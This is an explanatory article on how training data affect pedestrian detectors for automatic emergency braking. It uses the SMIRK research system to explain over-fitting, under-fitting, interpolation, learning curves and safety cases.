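# Over-fitting, under-fitting and the evidence that training data cover a detector's operating context

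## A detector learns its task from examples

A detector is a trained model that reports whether something of interest is present in its input, and usually where. Hospitals use detectors to find tumours in scans, factories to find cracks in castings, and carmakers to find pedestrians in camera images. A detector learns its task from examples rather than from hand-written rules. Engineers collect the examples, label each with the right answer, and run a procedure that adjusts the model so that its answers agree with the labels. These examples, called the training data, therefore determine much of what the detector can do. A model may perform poorly even on the training data (under-fitting), or perform clearly worse on new data of the same kind than on the training data (over-fitting). Once in use, it may also meet conditions that no example contained.

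Pedestrian detection for emergency braking is a well-documented case. A camera, often paired with radar, covers the road ahead, and the car brakes automatically when it is about to hit a person. Emergency braking in general now comes with nearly all new US vehicles up to 10,000 pounds, according to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026). Carmakers publish little about how they train their detectors, and the fullest open account comes from a research system named SMIRK, described in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022). Borg, Henriksson and colleagues built it for a driving simulator and released it with its data. Its pedestrians are computer-drawn figures, and its developers warn against using it in a real car, but every step is open to inspection.

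When SMIRK's radar picks up an object, a short routine estimates the time to collision, assuming that the car and the object keep their speed and direction. If the estimate is under four seconds, the system passes the latest camera image to the detector, a neural network with about 7.5 million adjustable numbers, or weights. If the detector finds a pedestrian, a second model checks whether the image resembles the training data, and a few hand-written rules reject physically implausible detections, such as a pedestrian in mid-air. If the detection passes both checks, the car brakes at full power.

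### What the detector reports and how it errs

For each image, the detector outputs a list of candidates. Each candidate has a class (SMIRK has only one, "pedestrian"), a box that marks its position in the image, and a confidence score between 0 and 1. SMIRK ignores any candidate that scores below a threshold of 0.448.

Testers also need a rule for when a box counts as a hit. They compare it with the box that marks the pedestrian's true position and compute the intersection over union (IoU):

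IoU = area that the two boxes share ÷ total area that they cover together

Suppose the true box is 40 pixels wide and 100 tall, and the detector's box is the same size but 10 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 3,000 pixels and together cover 5,000, so the IoU is 0.6. With a shift of 20 pixels, it falls to 2,000 ÷ 6,000, or 0.33. Borg and colleagues required an IoU of at least 0.5, so the first box counts as a hit and the second as an error. This cut-off is a convention, and it sometimes misleads. In one of their test images, the detector's box around a real pedestrian had an IoU of only 0.3 because something below the arm, probably a single pixel, had stretched the true box. The test recorded an error, although it would have been right for a car to brake for that pedestrian.

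A false negative is a real pedestrian that the detector misses, and recall is the share of real pedestrians that it finds. A false positive is a reported pedestrian that does not count as real in the test. The two errors create different hazards on the road. Borg and colleagues rated a missed pedestrian as the more severe hazard, with a high risk of death, but noted that the driver can still brake. They rated braking for a "ghost" as less severe but almost impossible to control, because the driver has no chance to counteract it.

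That second hazard, the false positive, is easy to underrate. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), is investigating heavy trucks whose emergency braking may stop them for no visible reason. NHTSA's *Automatic Emergency Braking Errors* (2025) counts 347 reports that may relate to the fault. Of these, 24 involve a crash, 13 an alleged injury and one a death. The reports cover false braking of every kind, not just braking for pedestrians who aren't there. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) closed an inquiry into a milder problem after finding no collisions. Teslas using cruise control and driver assistance had suddenly lost 10 to 20 mph, often on sunny roads with shadows across them. NHTSA treats that slowing as separate from emergency braking. The harm a false positive does depends a good deal on how hard the vehicle brakes and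 what is behind it.

Lowering the threshold makes the detector accept lower-scoring candidates, so it misses fewer people but causes more braking for people who are not there. The developers have to choose the threshold, because training does not set it.

### How examples set the weights

Training uses a number called the loss to measure how wrong the model currently is. SMIRK uses a standard loss, binary cross-entropy. For a single yes-or-no answer, let p be the probability that the model assigns to "pedestrian". The loss is −ln p if the right answer is yes and −ln(1 − p) if it is no. For a real pedestrian, the loss is about 0.1 when p is 0.9 and about 2.3 when p is 0.1, so confident mistakes add heavily to the loss. Detectors commonly add a term for misplaced boxes.

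The weights start out as arbitrary values and the first answers are worthless. The training program runs a small batch of images through the network (eight at a time for SMIRK), computes the loss, and works out for every weight whether a slight increase would raise or lower it. It then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the loss with respect to that weight

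This is gradient descent. Borg and colleagues went through their training images ten times this way. Nothing in the procedure refers to people, legs or coats. The loss depends only on the images, the labels and the weights.

A low loss on the training images shows only that the model fits those images, so developers divide their data into three sets. They fit the weights on the training data and use the validation data to compare versions and make choices such as the threshold. They keep the test data back until those choices are final, because a threshold chosen to perform well on certain images can't be tested fairly on the same images.

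The division is easy to get wrong with video, where neighbouring frames are almost identical. If one frame lands in training and the next in validation, the model can score well because it has trained on nearly the same image. Borg and colleagues kept all frames of a sequence on the same side of the split, with roughly 80% of the development images for training and the rest for validation. They also divided the simulator's eight human figures, using three for development, two for an internal test and three for a final test, which they call verification. Engineers from a different company, who had taken no part in building the model, ran the final test.

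### Why the data stand in for a specification

Conventional safety engineering begins with a specification, a written statement of what a component must do for every input. The specification for SMIRK's time-to-collision routine gives the formula and the four-second limit, and a reviewer can check the code against them line by line.

The detector also has requirements, but they specify only the result. *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues, 2020) sets out requirements for a self-driving car approaching a crossing. At 50 metres, the detector must identify the pedestrians on or near the crossing, place them within 50 centimetres of their true position, and miss each one in no more than one frame out of five. These requirements are exact, but they don't define which patterns of pixels are pedestrians, and nobody knows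 how to write that definition. "An upright shape with two legs" leaves out a wheelchair user and a woman in a long skirt, and includes a shop mannequin. Each correction to the definition brings new exceptions, which is why developers need a trained model.

The training examples therefore define what the written requirement leaves undefined. SMIRK's development data contained only three computer-drawn adults, an empty country road and a cylinder, so its detector in effect learned "pedestrian" as whatever distinguishes those adults from the road and the cylinder. A person reading the requirement would automatically include children, road workers and people with umbrellas, but the training procedure has no background knowledge with which to add them.

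Absence from SMIRK's training data did no visible harm to the detection of two figures but a good deal to that of a third. The verification data contained three figures, all new to the detector: a woman in business dress, a male road worker and a child. The detector found the woman and the worker in 99.9% of their images and the child in 93.9%. Of the 4,255 false negatives in the whole verification set, 4,126 were images of the child.

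Size probably explains the difference. Borg and colleagues broke down the results for children by distance. With the check for unfamiliar images switched on, 4,035 of the 4,174 misses were beyond 80 metres, which is outside the conditions SMIRK is meant for. Within 80 metres, the system detected 99.4% of the children. A distant child fills only a few pixels, quite possibly fewer than any adult did in the training images. The test cannot show whether training on children would have fixed this or whether any detector would fail with so few pixels.

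Gaps in the non-pedestrian examples matter too. The cylinder was the only non-pedestrian object in SMIRK's development data. The developers set the detector's threshold to produce one false positive per thousand validation images. The internal test added cones and spheres, and the rate within 80 metres was 4.2 per thousand, with cones triggering false positives about twice as often as spheres. The check for unfamiliar images cut the rate to 0.12 per thousand, but on the verification data it also rejected real pedestrians, raising the share missed within 50 metres from 0.18% to 3.2%.

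In both of these cases the test data contained what the training data lacked, which revealed the problem. Often the test data have the same gaps as the training data. Gauerhof and colleagues trained their detector on JAAD, a public collection of driving videos from North America and Eastern Europe, and then compared the collection with what a car on British roads would need. It had no fog, no runners, no people with disabilities, nobody with an umbrella or a waterproof jacket, and no pelican crossings (a British type with push-button signals). Most of its pedestrians were also much closer than the 50 metres at which the car has to decide. Because JAAD has no fog, a test on its images can't show how the detector does in fog, even if the overall score is excellent.

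### The conditions the detector will meet

Whether a gap matters depends on the detector's *operating context*, the conditions it meets after deployment. For a car sold in the United States, these include night. National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* explains that the US braking standard requires cars to detect pedestrians in both daylight and darkness and to brake for them at up to 45 mph. In November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the deadline for large manufacturers from 2029 to 2031. CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026) reports that the agency cited tests in which model year 2025 systems struggled at high speed and in low light. These tests do not isolate the cause, since poor performance in low light could come from too few night images in training or from a camera that records too little in the dark.

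The *operational design domain* (ODD) is a written statement of the conditions under which a system is designed to work. Gauerhof and colleagues wrote a short ODD for their car that covers UK roads in daylight and variable weather. SMIRK's is far narrower. It allows a single-lane country road in clear daytime weather with the sun overhead, a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic, and at most one pedestrian. An ODD makes the task smaller by excluding some conditions, but someone then has to make sure that the car does not carry on as normal when those conditions occur, for example at dusk. In Gauerhof and colleagues' scheme, the car switches to a fail-safe mode or hands control back to the driver.

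Even a careful ODD cannot list everything a detector may encounter. Every pedestrian in SMIRK's simulator is one of eight figures, but real streets have no such limit. "UK roads in daylight" includes a man carrying a mattress on his head and a child in a dinosaur costume, and no team will think of every such case beforehand. Safety engineers call an environment that nobody can fully specify at design time an *open context*. More data reduce the unknown part but never eliminate it.

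This is a problem for whoever has to approve the system, because a good test score covers only what the test contained. The usual answer is a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated context. Part of SMIRK's safety case is that the car must brake when a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. For that, the detector may miss no more than 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres, and in the independent test it missed 3.2%, with the check for unfamiliar images included. Each step can be challenged, and the last holds only if the test images resemble what the car will meet. Simon Burton, a safety engineer who works on automated driving, doubts that anyone can complete such an argument before deployment. He concludes in *Zen and the art of safety assurance for machine learning* that developers must keep monitoring performance in the field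 to find weaknesses in the trained function and wrong assumptions about the environment.

This raises two questions. What happens to a detector when it has too few examples, or many of the wrong kind? And how can anyone show that the examples suffice for the conditions the detector will meet, when there is no full specification to check them against?

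## What under-fitting and over-fitting mean

Engineers who blame a detector's failures on its training data usually speak of under-fitting or over-fitting. Both terms have fairly exact meanings in statistics, but safety engineers often use them more loosely, so a shortage of night-time pedestrians in the training data can count as over-fitting in one document and under-fitting in another.

### Training error and expected error

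Write f for a model, x for an input, y for the right answer and ℓ(f(x), y) for the loss on one example. The *training error* is the average loss over the n training examples:

Eₙ(f) = (1/n) × [ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

The *expected error*, E(f), is the average loss over all the examples the source could produce, weighted by how likely each one is. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, both quantities are the fraction of answers that are wrong.

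Nobody can compute the expected error, because that would take an endless supply of labelled images, so developers estimate it from test data. *Generalization*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, explains that the model's weights no longer change during testing, so measuring its error is simply a matter of estimating an average. The difference E(f) − Eₙ(f) is the *generalisation gap*.

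All of this assumes that the training examples and the new inputs come independently from the same source. Dive into Deep Learning warns that if the source changes between training and use, the theory is no help without a further assumption about how the old and new sources are related.

### Three parts of the excess error

Even the best conceivable detector makes mistakes, since some images show a pedestrian as three grey pixels in the rain. Call that detector f\*. The excess error is the amount by which the detector that comes out of training does worse than f\*, and Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, split it into three parts. Their split needs three more models:

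- f_F, the best model in the family that the developers have chosen, for example the best possible setting of the weights in one design of network;
- fₙ, the model in that family with the lowest training error;
- f_t, the model that training actually delivers.

The excess error is then

E(f_t) − E(f\*) = [E(f_F) − E(f\*)] + [E(fₙ) − E(f_F)] + [E(f_t) − E(fₙ)]

where each term is an average over the training sets that chance might have supplied. The first bracket is the *approximation error*: the best model of this type is not good enough. The second is the *estimation error*: a finite set of examples picked the wrong model from the family. The third is the *optimisation error*, which arises because training stopped short of the lowest training error.

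Suppose, with invented figures, that the best conceivable detector is wrong on 2% of images, the best network of the chosen design on 5%, the one with the lowest training error on 9%, and the one that the developers end up with on 10%. The excess error is 8 points, of which 3 are approximation error, 4 estimation error and 1 optimisation error. Bottou and Bousquet also set out how each part typically moves when the developers change something:

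| Change | Approximation error | Estimation error | Optimisation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger family of models | falls | rises | no fixed direction |
| More training examples | stays the same | falls | no fixed direction |
| Stopping further from the lowest training error | stays the same | stays the same | rises |

For simple families with d adjustable numbers, they give an upper limit on the estimation error that is proportional to √(d/n), where n is the number of training examples. Using four times as many examples halves this limit. If the invented detector's estimation error shrank in the same proportion, it would fall from 4 points to 2, but the 3 points of approximation error would not change however many images the developers bought.

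The last bracket can be negative. The model fₙ has the lowest training error but not necessarily the lowest expected error, so a procedure that stops early may produce a model with lower expected error.

Many textbooks give a similar explanation using the terms *bias* and *variance*. *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2019) cautions that these resemble approximation and estimation error but are not the same. Bias concerns the average prediction over many possible training sets, whereas approximation error concerns the single best model in the family.

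### The two definitions and the usual diagnosis

A model *under-fits* when it performs poorly even on its training data, usually because of a large approximation error or a large optimisation error. It *over-fits* when it performs clearly worse on new data of the same kind than on its training data, usually because of a large estimation error.

These definitions use only quantities that a developer can measure, unlike the three-part split, which depends on the unknown f\* and f_F. The standard diagnosis therefore compares training error with validation error. A model under-fits if both errors are high and close together, and over-fits if the training error is far below the validation error. A model can do both, for example with an error rate of 20% on the training images and 35% on new ones.

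This diagnosis is only approximate. A high training error may come from a model that is too simple, from training that ended too soon, or from images that lack the information the model needs. The previous section mentioned cars that struggle in low light, perhaps because the camera records too little in the dark. A detector in such a car may well do poorly on its own night-time training images. By the definition it under-fits, but a larger network would at best memorise those images. The gap also differs from the estimation error, because the gap compares one model on two sets of data, while the estimation error compares two models on new data. This distinction hardly matters for most simple models, because the two rise and fall together, but it matters a great deal for large neural networks.

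### "Too little data under-fits, too much over-fits"

People often sum the matter up in this formula, and as statistics it is wrong in both halves.

A polynomial of degree nine can pass exactly through any ten points with different x values. Its training error is then zero, but its predictions between the points may be absurd. This is over-fitting caused by too few points. If the same polynomial is fitted to a thousand noisy points, it can no longer pass through them all and has to follow the trend. The training error rises, the error on new points falls, and the gap between the two narrows. Dive into Deep Learning states the general rule that, for a fixed model, fewer training examples make over-fitting more likely and more severe.

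As for the second half, more data of the same kind does not make a model over-fit, and it doesn't cure one that is too simple. A straight line fitted to a curve is about as wrong after a million points as after a hundred. The extra points only pin down more exactly which straight line is the least bad. (More data can bring no gain, or do harm, for other reasons, such as bad labels or a lopsided mix.)

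The formula would be nearly right if it were about training time. A network trained for a single pass through its images may still perform poorly on all of them, and one trained for too long may have started to memorise errors in the labels.

### How safety engineers use the words

*Essential properties for safe behaviour of a perception function in automated driving* (Gauerhof, 2024) reprints a 2018 safety case by Gauerhof, Munk and Burton for a pedestrian detector. Its targets include having both over-fitting and under-fitting "sufficiently reduced". The safety case lists pretraining on a diverse dataset, regularisation, dropout and data augmentation as measures against over-fitting, all of them familiar from machine learning. Its one example of a measure against under-fitting is "a minimum amount of training data for each class variant", which a statistician would class as a measure against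 over-fitting.

An earlier paper with two of the same authors, *Making the Case for Safety of Machine Learning in Highly Automated Driving* (Burton, Gauerhof and Heinzemann, 2017), takes a different view of over-fitting and attributes it to a lack of diversity in the training data. *Sufficiency of training data*, the University of York's guidance on assuring robots and autonomous systems, keeps to the statistical sense. It counts an algorithm as over-fitted when its performance on test data falls significantly below its performance in training, and it lists coverage of all the operating scenarios as a further requirement.

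Much of the disagreement goes away once one judges each slice of the data separately, a slice being the part that shares a stated condition. Suppose 98% of the training pedestrians appear by day and 2% by night. Training then minimises

overall loss = 0.98 × (daytime loss) + 0.02 × (night-time loss)

If 98% of the training images are daytime and 2% are night-time, a change to the weights that lowers the daytime loss by 0.01 and raises the night-time loss by 0.4 still lowers the total loss, by 0.0098 − 0.008 = 0.0018. A small network that cannot fit all the images well will therefore fit the night images poorly, including those it trained on. This is under-fitting in the strict sense within the night slice, caused by having too few night examples relative to the rest. Requiring a minimum amount of data per variant is a sensible measure against it.

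A large network can fit the daytime majority and also memorise the few night images, in which case the same shortage of night images produces over-fitting. So Gauerhof, Munk and Burton place their measure correctly for some detectors but not for others, depending on the size of the network and how long it trains.

The 2017 remark about diversity is consistent with this. The estimation error falls as the number of *independent* examples grows, and near-copies add little. Ten thousand frames of three people in the same coats teach a detector little more about what people look like than three examples would. But the resulting gap appears only if the test images show other people. If the same three people were in both the training and test sets, the detector would pass.

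Slicing does not help when a condition is missing from the training data altogether, as fog was from the JAAD driving videos. That slice has no training performance to compare with, so neither "over-fitting" nor "under-fitting" applies. The talk of diversity invites readers to call the failure over-fitting, which suggests remedies such as dropout that have no bearing on it. The York guidance is clearer here because it treats coverage separately.

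### One detector by day and by night

Take a test set with 10,000 pedestrians, 9,800 by day and 200 by night. The detector finds 98% of the first group and 60% of the second:

(9,800 × 0.98 + 200 × 0.60) ÷ 10,000 = (9,604 + 120) ÷ 10,000 = 97.24%

An overall recall of 97.24% looks respectable. The night slice holds 2% of the pedestrians and 80 of the 276 misses, or 29%.

The 60% recall on new night images can indicate over-fitting or under-fitting, depending on the detector's recall on the night images in its training data, which test reports often leave out. If the training recall at night is 99%, the detector learned those images but did not generalise to new ones, so it over-fits at night, with a gap of 39 points. If the training recall is 65%, the detector did not learn even the training images well, so it under-fits.

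The overall figures would hardly distinguish the two cases. If the training data have the same mix of day and night, and daytime training recall is 99%, then overall training recall is 99.0% in the over-fitting case and 98.3% in the under-fitting case. Anyone comparing either number with 97.24% would see a gap of one or two points and probably not investigate further.

The remedies differ, though. The over-fitting detector needs more night-time images of pedestrians, with new people, streets, coats and street lamps. Counting each existing night image ten times in the loss would help very little, because the detector already finds 99% of the people in those images. For the under-fitting detector, the same reweighting is worth trying first, because it takes little effort and makes errors on night images count for more. A larger network or longer training may also help. If none of these raises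 the training recall, the developers should check the labels and the camera before paying for more images.

With only 200 pedestrians, the true night recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 53% to 67%. The range is wider if the pedestrians come from frames of the same video, because those frames are not independent. The 39-point gap is much too large to be explained by chance, but the 5-point gap between 65% and 60% could be. The developers must also use the same confidence threshold on both sets and compare false positives as well as recall, because lowering the threshold tends to increase both.

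Slicing also requires someone to record which images belong to which slice. A weakness linked to an unlabelled attribute stays hidden in the average. Gauerhof, Munk and Burton recommend labelling images with attributes unrelated to the detection task, such as weather, light and contrast, and checking whether errors correlate with any of them.

### Networks that fit their training data exactly

The diagnosis from training and test error suits models that are too small to memorise their data, but large neural networks can memorise theirs. Zhang and colleagues showed this in a 2017 experiment, which Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) recount in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*. Zhang's team replaced the labels in a standard set of images with random ones, so that there was nothing to learn. The networks still fitted these labels almost perfectly, but failed on new images. With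 the true labels, the same networks again reached a very low training error but also did well on new images.

Classical theory gives no reason to expect the second result. Its guarantees cover families of models that are too limited to fit arbitrary labels. This family plainly wasn't, so the guarantees leave the question open. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), a textbook, notes that the classical trade-off would suggest, but does not prove, that learning should be impossible for some networks in practical use.

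Statisticians call a perfect fit *interpolation*. Sterkenburg and colleagues explain why it is awkward for the definition of over-fitting. Suppose some labels are wrong or ambiguous, so that even the best possible model has an expected error of q. A model that fits the training data exactly has zero training error, but its expected error is at least q, so the gap between the two is at least q however much data it has. If q is 5%, an interpolating network with the lowest possible expected error still has a gap of 5 percentage points.

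Nikolaou (2026), in *What Interpolators Store and What They Express*, gives an example with exact figures. Each input has one informative feature with eight possible values and 16 irrelevant yes-or-no features. The labels are noisy enough that the best possible classifier is wrong 15% of the time. Nikolaou trained five learners on 4,096 examples, and all five had a training error of 0.1%:

| Learner | Excess over the best possible error |
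|---|---|
| Memorise-and-smooth | 0.1 points |
| Random forest | 0.5 points |
| Gradient boosting | 6.4 points |
| Nearest neighbour | 12.5 points |
| Full-depth decision tree | 13.1 points |

Nikolaou built the learner in the top row to show the mechanism. It stores the whole training set as a look-up table. For an input that is in the table, it returns the stored label, even if that label is wrong. For any other input, it takes a majority vote among the training examples that share the informative feature. There are more than 500,000 possible inputs, so fewer than one new input in a hundred is in the table, and the learner almost never returns a memorised wrong label for a new input. The decision tree memorises the same wrong labels, but in the tree they also cause errors on new inputs nearby.

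Judged by the gap, all five learners over-fit, the best by 15 points and the worst by 28, yet the best is practically perfect. Nikolaou explains this by separating what a model stores from what it *expresses*, meaning how much its prediction for a new input would change if it were retrained on a fresh sample. Every interpolating model stores the same amount of label noise, but the good ones express very little of it.

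Researchers have adjusted their vocabulary to describe such cases. *Deep learning (2021)*, a survey by statisticians, keeps "overfitting" in its literal sense of fitting too closely and calls the harmless kind benign. Sterkenburg and colleagues prefer "benign interpolation", because "over-fitting" already implies bad predictions, which makes a benign version sound like a contradiction. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) describes a scale from benign to catastrophic. A benign fit passes through every training point and is right almost everywhere else, a tempered one is roughly right but clearly less accurate, and a catastrophic one is wrong everywhere between the points.

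It is hard to predict which of these a given network will show. *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (2026) surveys results in which over-fitting in small two-layer networks is benign when the inputs have very many dimensions but only tempered when they have one. In other results it surveys, changing the loss function turns tempered over-fitting into catastrophic over-fitting. The theory is most complete for linear models, and none of these results establishes which kind of over-fitting a pedestrian detector will show.

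Opinions differ on how much remains to explain. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, reproduces the effect with a polynomial of degree 150 and a penalty that grows with the power of x. Given points on a line, it draws a line. Given pure noise, it fits the noise. Wilson argues that a flexible model with a preference for simple solutions is all it takes, and that a bound decades old already covers the case. For a loss between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ,

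E(h) ≤ Eₙ(h) + √{[ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)] ÷ 2n}

Here P(h) is a weight we assign to each model h before seeing the data, with larger weights for models that compress into shorter files. With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, a model that compresses to 1,000 bits (P = 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰) has a gap of at most 8.3 points. At a million bits the bound exceeds 1, so it is useless. The best bounds of this type are informative even for large networks. Wilson cites one that limits the error of a network with millions of weights to 16.6% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes.

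Sterkenburg and colleagues object to explanations that rest on the simplicity of the individual model. They argue that whether a model is simple depends on the code used to describe it, and they know of no theorem that links this kind of simplicity to good predictions. Wilson's bound seems to be such a theorem, but it holds for any weights P fixed in advance, including weights that favour very contorted models. The guarantee therefore comes from favouring the right models beforehand, whether or not they are simple. Researchers have observed, but not derived, that compressible models are the right ones for photographs. The dispute has little practical importance for a safety engineer, because a ceiling of 16.6% is above the 7% of pedestrians that SMIRK may miss, and it holds only if new images come from the same source as the old.

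Curth (2024), in *Classical Statistical (In-Sample) Intuitions Don't Generalize Well*, offers a simpler reason why interpolation looks so wrong to people trained in statistics. Many textbook results concern predictions at the same inputs as the training data, with fresh noise in the outcomes. Reproducing the old noise necessarily makes those predictions worse. In machine learning, models are tested on new inputs, where reproducing the old noise may not make predictions worse.

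The definition of over-fitting can stay, as long as nobody treats the gap as a measure of harm. Developers choosing between two detectors should compare their errors on held-out data, slice by slice, and use the gap to work out what to do next. The gap is less useful even for this with an interpolating network, which finds practically every pedestrian in its training images, by night as well as by day. With such a network, the 65% case in the example above can't occur. Every weakness shows up as a gap, so developers can't identify a neglected slice from the training figures alone.

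Nikolaou proposes training a model on each half of the data and comparing the two models' predictions on unlabelled inputs. Among interpolating models, less disagreement tends to go with less excess error. On 15 real datasets with noisy labels, the accuracy shortfall from the best available choice was 60% smaller when models were chosen this way than when they were chosen with a held-out set. The method is attractive where labels are scarce, but it fails for models that under-fit, because two detectors that both overlook people in dark coats will agree in those cases even though both are wrong.

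### Countermeasures in training

Developers have several ways to reduce over-fitting without collecting new data. The most common form of *regularisation*, weight decay, adds a penalty for large weights to the loss:

new loss = old loss + λ × (sum of the squared weights)

The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. According to Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization in Deep Learning*, the penalty at its usual settings doesn't keep a model from fitting arbitrary labels, contrary to the classical account, and networks with weight decay still fit their training data exactly. The penalty may help because it steers training towards models that happen to suit real data. If λ is too large, the detector under-fits.

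*Dropout* switches off a random selection of the network's units at each training step, which makes the network less dependent on any one of them. It is now standard, although Dive into Deep Learning calls the theory behind it "mysterious".

Zhang and colleagues trained networks with and without weight decay, dropout and data augmentation. Networks trained with none of the three still did very well on new images, though slightly worse. In most cases, the networks could still fit random labels closely when these methods were used. The methods are therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for good results, and a safety case that only records their use shows little about over-fitting.

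*Early stopping* ends training when the validation error has stopped falling for some number of passes through the data. It works because networks tend to fit correctly labelled examples first and mislabelled ones later. Dive into Deep Learning considers it crucial when labels are noisy, but it has little benefit when labels are clean and the classes clearly distinct. It can also cause under-fitting in rare slices. In the day-and-night example, a 10-point improvement in night recall raises overall recall by 0.2 points, so a rule based only on the overall figure may end training while the detector is still getting better at night. Tracking each slice separately avoids this if the validation set has enough night images to give a steady reading.

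*Data augmentation* adds mirrored, cropped, blurred, brightened or darkened copies of the training images. It comes closest to supplying new data, and it would be natural to try for the detector that over-fits at night. But a mirrored image still shows the same pedestrian in the same coat. A darkened daytime photograph lacks headlamp glare, wet reflections and the grain that a camera produces in poor light, and the developers can add these only if they know that the detector will encounter them.

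## What too little training data does to a detector

When augmentation is not enough, developers have to work out which examples are missing. The whole training set may be too small. It may be large but contain very few examples from one slice, such as children at night. Or it may contain no examples of something the detector will encounter on the road.

A training set that is too small overall tends to raise errors of every type, most of all in hard cases. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared two versions of a Waymo detector for self-driving cars in *STELLAR*. The detector combines cameras, radar and laser scanning. In their example scenes, the version trained on about 50 million driving examples placed boxes around distant objects more accurately than the one trained on 12.8 million.

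If only one slice of the training data has too few examples, misses and badly placed boxes concentrate there and average performance hardly changes. If a kind of object is absent from the data, the detector may miss nearly all objects of that kind, or report unfamiliar objects as pedestrians, as SMIRK did with cones. Confidence scores give little warning, partly because a detector produces no score for a person it misses completely. *UnrealEvent* (2026) describes a detector for event cameras, which record changes in brightness instead of full pictures. After training on simulated data alone, it missed about 90% of real pedestrians, yet the few it found had scores of 0.63 to 0.70.

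### Learning curves

To find out whether the whole set is too small, developers train the same model on larger and larger samples and plot the test error against the number of examples, n. The result often looks roughly like this:

error ≈ a·n^(−b) + c

The first term is the reducible part of the error, and b sets how fast it falls as training data are added. Halving the reducible part takes 2^(1/b) times as much data, which is 4 times as much if b is 0.5 and about 10 times if b is 0.3. Cutting it to a tenth takes 100 times as much data if b is 0.5 and over 2,000 times if b is 0.3.

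The constant c does not fall with more training data, because it consists of the approximation error and the mistakes that even the best possible detector would make. A larger network or a better camera can lower c, but it also produces a new curve, which the developers have to measure.

*Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) explains where such curves can come from. Suppose that driving consists of separate situations and that a model learns each one from a single example. With K equally common situations, the share still unlearned after n examples is e^(−n/K). For 1,000 situations, this is 37% after 1,000 examples and 0.7% after 5,000. Real roads have a few very common situations and a long tail of rare ones. If the frequency of the k-th most common situation is proportional to 1/k², the unlearned share is roughly 0.69/√n, which is a power law with b = 0.5. This share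 is lower after 1,000 examples, at 2.2%, but is still 1.0% after 5,000. A heavier tail gives a smaller b.

In this model, the remaining errors increasingly come from rare situations, which random collection rarely captures. According to the paper, error can fall exponentially when developers choose the training examples instead of drawing them at random.

*Scaling Remote Sensing Foundation Models* (2025) reports a good fit to the formula for models trained on 5,000 to 1 million aerial and satellite images. Li, Huang and colleagues found a less clean fit for their driving detector. Its loss fell with every increase in data, but the curve flattened. They suspect the cause is the labels, most of which came from another model, and repetition in the driving data, but they did not test either explanation.

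### Estimating the need in advance

The formula suggests an attractive shortcut. Developers could fit the curve to a small sample, set the error to their target and solve for n:

n ≈ [(target − c) ÷ a]^(−1/b)

Very different curves can agree closely on a small sample. Suppose a detector's error is 25% with 1,000 images and 15% with 4,000. A curve with b = 0.5 and c = 5% passes through both points, as does one with b = 0.37 and c = 0. At 2,000 images the two differ by only 0.2 points, which chance could easily hide. Reaching a 6% error requires 400,000 images on the first curve and 48,000 on the second. Reaching 4% requires about 145,000 on the second curve and is impossible on the first, where error never falls below 5%.

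In *How Much More Data Do I Need?*, Lucas, Acuna and colleagues (2022) measured the problem on real data. A classifier needed 900,000 images from ImageNet, a large photo collection, to reach 67% accuracy. They fitted four types of curve to results from the first 600,000 images. The predictions of accuracy at 900,000 were off by 1 to 6 percentage points, but the estimates of the data needed were off by 120,000 to 310,000 images, because accuracy rises so slowly at that stage. Fits to results from only 125,000 images were much worse. The type of curve that predicted accuracy best from that sample would have led them to collect about 4.5 million images in the first round, five times as many as needed.

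They also simulated data collection for a detector that locates objects in three dimensions, starting with 10% of a driving dataset. Relying on a single power-law estimate could leave developers with as little as 56% of the data they needed. Estimates from eight types of curve gave a range that contained the amount required 88% of the time, but on average the range ran from 0.56 to 31 times that amount.

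Lucas and colleagues therefore recommend collecting data in up to five rounds, refitting the curve after each, and aiming somewhat above the target. In their simulations, this usually gave between 1.03 and 2.5 times the minimum amount of data needed. The simulations assumed that the model and the sampling method stayed the same between rounds, which is rarely true of a real project.

*How many samples to label for an application given a foundation model?* (2025) used large pretrained models to classify chest X-rays and found a more encouraging result. The slope of the learning curve at only 50 training examples correlated strongly with final performance. This correlation helps predict which tasks will go well, but it doesn't guarantee a good estimate of the number of images needed. Classifying a whole X-ray is also a different task from locating a pedestrian.

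### When missing examples are the cause

A high miss rate in a rare slice does not prove that rarity caused it, since rare cases are often hard as well. Testing this requires changing the training data and nothing else. *The EuroCity Persons Dataset* (2018) reports such an experiment on daytime street images from European cities. The researchers trained a standard detector, Faster R-CNN, on four selections of pedestrians. Training ignored the people left out, so the detector did not learn to treat them as background.

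The figures below are log-average miss rates. This measure averages the percentage of pedestrians missed over detector settings that allow between 0.01 and 1 false positives per image.

| Pedestrians in the training data | Ordinary test cases | Small | Heavily hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 40 pixels tall, at most 40% hidden | 7.4 | 23.4 | 50.8 |
| Also smaller people, from 20 pixels | 7.3 | 16.6 | 52.0 |
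| Also people up to 80% hidden | 7.9 | 24.1 | 34.2 |
| Both additions | 8.1 | 17.1 | 33.9 |

Missing training examples caused some, but not all, of the detector's misses. Adding heavily hidden people to the training data removed about a third of the misses among such people, but made results on ordinary cases half a point worse. Training on small people did not help the detector find hidden ones, or vice versa. Even with the right examples, the detector missed a third of heavily hidden pedestrians.

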